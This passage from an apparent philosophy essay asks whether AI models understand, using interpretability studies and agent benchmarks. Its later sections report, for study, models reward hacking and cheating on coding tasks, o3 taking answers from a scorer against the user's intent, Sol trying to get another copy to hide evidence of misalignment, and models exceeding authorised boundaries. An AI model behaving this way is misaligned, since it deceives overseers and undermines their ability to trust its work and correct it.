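Someone who holds a model-based account will want to know what produced each answer. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 capture something about addition, though perhaps less than the school method, which works for numbers of any length. In ConceptARC, o3's stated rules matched its grids about 98% of the time, which suggests that it had used the numbers for the colours. But the addition case shows that a model's explanation can be plausible and describe a correct method that the model did not use, so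 better evidence has to come from probes and other direct examinations of the model's inner states.

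## Whether models build an inner model of a task

Anthropic's researchers knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misreported how it added numbers because they had traced the arithmetic inside it. On a model-based account of understanding, researchers should look inside a system for an inner model, a structure that mirrors the parts and relations of a domain and that the system uses to produce its outputs. They need one method to show that a structure mirrors the domain and another to show that the system uses it.

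### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict some property of the text from those numbers. For example, researchers might want to know whether a model tracks if the water is on in stories about plumbing. They run the model on many stories, record the activations, label each set "on" or "off", and train the probe to predict the labels. Then they test the probe on new stories.

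The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive total means "off" and a negative one means "on". With two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, a story that produces the activations 3 and 1 gets

(2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) − 1 = 4

and the probe's answer is "off". Activations of 0 and 2 would give −3, or "on". Real layers have thousands of activations, but the sum works in the same way.

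An accurate probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. A probe may also pick up the wrong property. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a probe meant to detect politicians may really detect people, or politics.

Researchers therefore also change the activations so that the probe's reading flips from "off" to "on", let the model continue from there, and check whether its output changes to match. If the output now includes a warning that water will spray out when the valve is removed, those activations helped produce it.

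### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, which Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

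The network received only such lists, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. This second network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

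They then probed the network for whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%, but a slightly more complex, nonlinear probe reduced the error rate to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of its success came from what the trained network had learned rather than from the probe itself.

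For the intervention, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. When they repeated this with positions that can't arise in a real game, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions are better evidence because no game in the training data could have contained them.

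The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect the wrong properties. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network encodes each Othello disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work well, and adding or subtracting the matching vectors changes the predicted moves. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

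### Taxi routes through impossible streets

Legal moves in a game are often easy to guess, so a system can predict them well with a poor inner model or none. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

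Their own test relies on the fact that two histories leading to the same situation must leave the same options open. They applied it to taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

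| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe identifies the intersection | Same options from the same place (perfect = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Shortest on altered maps | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random wanderings | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

The first network also found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when two taxis with the same destination reached the same corner by different routes, the networks often allowed one taxi a series of turns that they ruled out for the other, even though both had the same streets ahead of them.

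Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the third network's routes. It contained streets that couldn't exist, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to genuine routes at the same rate as the network made them, then drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

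They then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. With no detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-route network were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random wanderings did far better, with 74% of its routes valid even when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. This network's map had the impossible streets, so a network can handle detours rather well even if its map looks absurd.

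The same contrast appeared when Vafa and colleagues retested the Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down at once when they altered its moves. Expert players and taxi drivers usually make sensible choices, so a network trained on their moves or routes meets fewer of the odd situations that would force it to learn the whole board or map. Writing about taps is more like the championship games, because it covers the faults and repairs that usually come up. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the best Othello results to language models.

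Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They also tested whether it would accept the same further clues after two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and on this test it scored only 0.21.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

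F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict the movements of planets, as Kepler did, has also learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

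Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had already organised its information around masses and distances, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fit those predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true masses and positions to a comparison system, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

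*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

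Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it could read off the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the dimensions less well.

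A little mechanics explains the difference. If nothing pulled on a planet, it would repeat its last step in a straight line. The sun's pull bends its path, so over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only the last two positions must compute the acceleration, or something equivalent, and acceleration is proportional to force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it. Networks with longer histories made smaller errors, so fitting an ellipse is also the better way to predict.

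This is a good reply to anyone who concluded that such networks can't represent forces, but it is weaker evidence that they understand gravity. Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't intervene, so they haven't shown that the network relies on the forces it encodes. Their simulated sun also had the same strength in every example, whereas masses varied in the earlier study. And they got Newton's forces by choosing a design that suited Newton's law, which nobody could do for an undiscovered law. They describe the long-history networks as curve-fitters. I would put it less harshly if the comparison is with Kepler's own work, because a system with an accurate model of ellipses has some claim to understand the shape of orbits, though not why orbits have that shape.

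Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks further to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. The networks had often recovered only enough of the board to find the legal moves. The interventions by Li and colleagues still show that a network can use its encoding of the board to choose moves. But the wrong boards show that this encoding may be of little help with a new task, whereas someone who knows the streets of a city can use that knowledge for any errand.

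### Clock arithmetic and grokking

The clearest case of a network that found a general principle comes from clock arithmetic. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Another way to get the answer is to turn the hour hand from the top of the clock, 30 degrees for each hour. Seven hours is 210 degrees and eight is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90 degrees, which leaves the hand at 3 without any need to subtract 12.

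Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums of this kind, with 113 numbers on the clock instead of 12. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums outside the training set, as a system that had memorised the examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

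The network had learned to add by rotation. It represented each number as an angle, using the angle's cosine and sine, and combined two angles a and b with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 7 + 8 on the ordinary clock, the first formula gives (−0.866 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.866) = 0, and the second gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.866 × −0.866) = 1. Only a quarter turn has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the answer is 3.

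The network scored each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the correct one. With 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network solved this by doing the sum on five circles at once, each turning at a different speed. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, for example, the neighbour would score only about 0.44. Some more distant wrong answers score well on a fast circle, but they differ from circle to circle, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

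Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off parts of the network. In one test they removed the rotations to see what memorisation could do alone, and in another they kept only the rotations. The rotations had formed gradually, well before the jump. Accuracy on new sums peaked only as the network lost its memorised answers, which happened because the training penalised large weights. The networks didn't grok without this or a similar pressure towards simplicity.

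This network is much more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP, and it meets Wilkenfeld's criterion of compression very well. But it outputs only numbers, so it can't articulate anything, which makes it the reverse of the child who reads out the leaflet on taps. Anyone who thinks understanding requires being able to give reasons must deny that the network understands modular addition.

### Task vectors

A model may also have an inner state that represents the task itself, not just features of a domain such as Othello boards or orbits. Given the prompt "apple: red, lime: green, corn:", a language model will probably continue with "yellow", even though nobody has told it that the task is to name the colour. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took a model's activations from examples like these and inserted them while it processed a new word with no examples.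 The model often still did the task. This intervention shows that the model uses the inserted pattern, known as a task vector, and doesn't merely contain it.

A task vector selects a task, but the rest of the network has to be able to do it. The vector is more like a plumber's job sheet than her ability to do the job. It is also limited in which tasks it can specify. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a task vector works like a single example blended from the ones in the prompt, and reports that it fails on relations too complex for one example to convey.

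### Principles mixed with shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding, each a way of connecting things. In conceptual understanding, a system connects the different forms in which the same thing appears. Their example is a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge.

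State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can track changes in those facts. The Othello network does this for the state of its board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them, such as the rotations that produce sums in clock arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, some principled and others little better than a look-up table. They don't conclude that models generally understand what they talk about. When a Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for instance, one pathway promotes sports in general while another goes straight from the name to basketball. Even the Othello network has some crude rules for particular squares, and it seems to rely less on its internal model of the board near the end of a game.

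Researchers have found a circuit in language models that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and fruit with sensible premises, although Beckmann and Queloz count both as valid. They think this undermines trust in a model's answers, because we can't tell from a long run of successes which mechanisms produced them.

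Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view by defining understanding. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of some property of a target if it contains an inner model that captures real regularities in the target, has stable links to the target, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its data has none.

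Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually "fractured", which he calls the fractured understanding hypothesis. On this view, their inner variables often don't match the natural variables of the target, and their competence tends to be spread over many fragments that each work locally, whereas a scientist would look for a few principles that work everywhere. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

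The hypothesis fits the orbit network well, since that network yielded five formulas for five samples. But the mismatch of variables seems less serious than the fragments. A spectator wouldn't describe an Othello board in terms of "mine" and "yours", but these terms suit a player choosing a move at least as well as "black" and "white" do.

People also combine shortcuts with deeper knowledge. An experienced plumber who hears that a tap is dripping thinks of the washer at once, without working through how a valve holds back water. We don't doubt that she understands taps, because when the customer mentions ceramic discs, she drops the shortcut and reasons from what she knows about valves. Beckmann and Queloz think this ability to override shortcuts is distinctive of people.

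A mixture of principles and shortcuts can therefore count as understanding, provided that the model relies on the principle where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This varies from one target to another, even within a single model. Suppose a model has an inner structure that captures how valves seal, and also strongly associates drips with washers. The association does no harm if the structure determines the model's answer about the ceramic-disc tap. But if the association determines the answer, the model understands the tap no better than the neighbour who says "It'll be the washer", whatever else a probe might find inside it.

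## Whether acting in the world makes a model a participant in a practice

The neighbour who says "It'll be the washer" can open the tap and find that she is wrong, or a plumber can tell her. For philosophers who explain meaning through shared practices, being open to this kind of correction is a large part of understanding anything. Together, their accounts require a participant to act as well as talk, to be open to correction by shared standards, to stand by her commitments or openly take them back, and to answer for her work if it fails. A text-only model can meet few of these requirements, but an agent that repairs a shop's sales program at least does something that can go right or wrong.

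### Finding out what counts as winning

An agent usually starts with somebody's instructions, so a critic can say the action belongs to that person. Fenoglio calls the work of agents "delegated human agency". People define the objectives, constraints and stopping point, and the system selects and carries out operations within those limits.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of games in which an agent has to work out more of the task for itself. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The agent's only instructions are that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to learn by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning.

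The scoring rewards agents that learn quickly. For each completed level, the Foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the agent took, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that took 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games in which at least two of them completed every level. People can therefore solve all the games, but many individuals fail at some of them.

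When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

This is good evidence that an agent can discover a standard that nobody has described to it. Fenoglio could reply that people still designed the win conditions and told the agent to try to win. That is true, but an apprentice plumber also has to find out what the people around him count as a finished job, and working to a standard he didn't invent doesn't make him a tool.

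The games also differ from a practice in that software determines when a player has won, and no player can dispute the result. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A shopkeeper and her accountant might disagree about whether March's total should include goods that a customer returned in April. Each could give reasons, and an agent can't settle the disagreement by trying actions until the screen changes.

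### Which system played the games

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is the software that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of what has happened. Astra's two scores came from the same model in different harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

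| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The article also corrects a comparison TNW had printed between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol had played in the standard harness, so its score should be compared with the 62.7% Astra scored there.

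The adapter should not be credited with understanding the games, because it contains no information about them. It only lets the model keep what it has already worked out. A plumber who forgot her reasoning every minute and had to rely on her notes would probably work badly too, and if a doctor restored her memory, she would still be the one repairing the taps.

Some harnesses do contain their builders' understanding. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for a few of the games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers presumably deserve part of the credit for the 97.1%, since their strategy suited the first game but not the second.

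Chen and colleagues would call Astra an embedded system in either harness. The agent that repairs the sales program is also an embedded system, and its developer could make it much better or worse at the job by changing only the harness.

### What counts as a repair

After editing the sales program, an agent can run it and compare the monthly total with the daily figures. But the shopkeeper wants a program that will also be right next month. The lazy programmer's version, with March's total typed in, would pass the check, so the check is only a proxy for what the shopkeeper wants.

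METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" depended heavily on how it treated successes achieved by cheating. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task rules out. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

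| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long repairs, does four properly, cheats on three and fails at three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than these repairs. Leaving out the cheating gives 4 out of 7, or about 57%, and counting it as success gives 70%. In both of those cases the horizon is longer than these repairs, and the estimate may have to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks in the test. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

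METR's usual method makes sense if the question is whether a model does what people asked. It may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to make the proper repair. More runs of the same kind wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because people first have to decide what counts as doing the task.

Other models cheat too. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, explicitly cheated on programming problems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in task specifications, in settings that included non-coding tasks.

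### Understanding what the user wanted and doing something else

A newcomer may break a rule because they don't know it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that models often know the rules they break. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program but planned to take the correct answer from the scoring system instead of calculating it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

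The rate of cheating varied a great deal. METR found it in 8 of 1,087 runs on one set of tasks, or 0.7%, and in 39 of 128 on another, or about 30%. On the second set, o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and METR tried adding four different requests to the prompt:

- Asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, o3 planned to cheat in 95% of runs.
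- Asked not to cheat, it did so in 80%.
- Asked not to "reward hack", the usual term for this behaviour, it did so in 70%.
- Told that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease and asked to take no shortcuts, it also did so in 70%.

METR ran each version 20 times, so the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs.

METR concludes that such models can understand what users want but seem misaligned with users' goals. A critic could call this another potemkin, since o3 could state the standard but didn't apply it. An inferentialist might add that anyone who grants that a plan isn't what the user asked for has granted a reason to drop it. METR's question also came after the plan and drew attention to the problem, and it is easier to recognise a fault when somebody asks about it than to notice it while working.

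The lazy programmer is a better comparison. If the shopkeeper asked, he would admit that she didn't want him to type in March's total, and that he did it because he wanted to go home. As for o3, METR thinks it learned to cheat in training because cheating earned it high scores.

Attempts at concealment also suggest some grasp of the standard. An apprentice plumber who hides a bad joint behind a panel presumably knows what his trainer would think of it. OpenAI shared incidents with METR that included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

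On an ability-based account, it therefore seems likely that o3 often understood what the user wanted, but that this understanding had too little influence on what it did. Haugeland's followers would still deny that it understood, because it didn't hold itself to the standard. Where o3 said that its cheating was what the user wanted, it may have misunderstood the task or treated it as a puzzle in which unusual solutions were welcome.

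METR knew of only one person who had cheated on the same tasks in the way the models did, although people earned more for higher scores. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do this.

Developers can correct a model by penalising it whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Wittgenstein raised the same difficulty with the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000. Penalties for every detected case fit the rules "don't cheat" and "don't cheat where anyone can see" equally well.

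Newer models may look better, but that doesn't settle which rule they have learned. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a single test by Astra's own developer, and a model that had learned either rule could get a perfect result. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

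### Promises from one session to the next

Suppose in June the agent tells the shopkeeper it won't alter the totals for past months, because she has already sent them to her accountant. Whether it still acts on this an hour later depends partly on its harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's performance can depend on what it retains between moves. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

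Those settings preserve a plan within one run. To act on a promise it made in June in a new conversation in July, the agent would need a record of it. Van Duijn and colleagues list further training and explicit memory management among the ways to give agents a memory. If a notes file contained the line "Don't alter past totals", the agent would probably comply. But it would probably comply just as readily if the shopkeeper had written the line, so the note seems more like an instruction than a promise the agent is keeping.

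People also rely on diaries, but a promise binds a person even when she forgets it. A plumber who forgets that she promised to come on Tuesday has still let her customer down and owes an apology. Better memory would make an AI agent more reliable, but that alone wouldn't turn its outputs into promises.

It is also hard to say what the promise would bind. A developer can run the same weights in thousands of shops at once, and one copy may have no access to what another has told its user. The developer may also replace the model in August with a newer one that reads the same notes. A plumbing firm faces a similar problem when its staff leave, so the firm itself makes the promise, whichever plumber turns up. The agent together with its records is therefore a better candidate for keeping commitments than the model alone. But if the firm breaks its promise, the customer can demand her money back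 from it.

### Who answers for the damage

Suppose the agent changes an old total, and the shopkeeper sends the wrong figure to the tax office. The tax office will write to her, not to the agent. She may blame the consultant who gave the agent permission to edit old records, or the developer whose training rewarded it for passing checks.

Fenoglio discusses a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI models pursuing a narrow objective in an evaluation combined exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond the boundary set for them. Fenoglio argues that people who describe this as an agent escaping control confuse control with accountability. Control can fail because software acts faster than anyone can supervise it, but that doesn't make the software accountable. People had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions detected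 the breach, contained it and answered for it.

He is right that nothing becomes responsible just by getting out of control. If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence, the farmer has to deal with the neighbour. People answered for the incident, but that doesn't show that only people could. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee causes, and we can still blame the employee.

Nobody has a way to hold an agent to account for what it does. A developer can retrain it, restrict its permissions or withdraw it, but people do much the same with faulty equipment. Accountability would require a response from the agent, such as a defence of what it did, or an admission of fault and an effort to put things right. Agents can already do part of this. An agent that learns a shopkeeper's tax figure is wrong may be able to identify the edit that caused the error, explain it and restore the old total.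 But it can't compensate the shopkeeper, and it has no reputation of its own to lose with her.

### Tools, apprentices and children

Fenoglio concludes that agents are tools within human practices. He compares the user to a pilot, who is still needed as aircraft grow more sophisticated because nobody else would be there to judge and take responsibility. He also considers people who produce software by describing what they want to a model. An experienced developer gets sound results, while a novice gets a program that looks right but fails under inspection. The model is the same in both cases, so he attributes the difference to what the human knows.

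That explains the difference between the two results, but not how much the model contributed to either. A skilled plumber would get better work out of an apprentice than a householder would, even if the apprentice were fairly competent. The example also has little bearing on agents that work without guidance, as Astra did in the games.

An apprentice's training suggests that participation in a practice comes in degrees. In his first week, an apprentice plumber carries the tools, and the plumber is responsible for all the work. Later he fits washers and the plumber checks them. Eventually he signs off his own work, and customers bring their complaints to him. He becomes a plumber gradually. Children learn to speak in a similar way. When a two-year-old points at the sink and says "tap wet", adults agree or correct her as if she had made a claim, long before they would hold her responsible for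 one. Treating her this way is part of how they teach her to make claims.

If participation comes in degrees, an agent that finds an unstated goal and repairs its own mistakes might already participate in a practice to a small degree, even though it isn't accountable for anything. A critic can object that the apprentice was a full participant in most of life before he touched a tap. He knows what it is to owe someone a finished job because he has made and broken promises to friends. A baby has no such history, but she has needs of her own and retains what adults teach her from one day to the next. When a shopkeeper corrects an agent, the correction may last only for that conversation, and the developer decides whether it ever affects the weights.

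A defender of degrees can accept all this as a reason to place today's agents low on the scale. But if a participant's standing depends on how others treat it, an agent's abilities alone can't move it up. People would also have to treat the agent differently, as the plumber does with the apprentice when she stops checking his washers. Treatment alone isn't enough either. The Roman emperor Caligula supposedly planned to make his horse a consul, but the horse couldn't have carried out a consul's duties. An agent could do more, since it can give reasons for a repair and revise the repair when someone objects.

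An agent might understand the fault in the sales program even without any standing. A retired programmer who reads the code for pleasure answers to nobody, and she can still see why the last day is missing. A follower of Wittgenstein or Brandom would reply that she learned to read programs among people who corrected her and held her to what she said. On that view, the agent's history matters more than whether anyone will hold it responsible for this repair. Sambrotta would say that the agent's training lacked that kind of correction.
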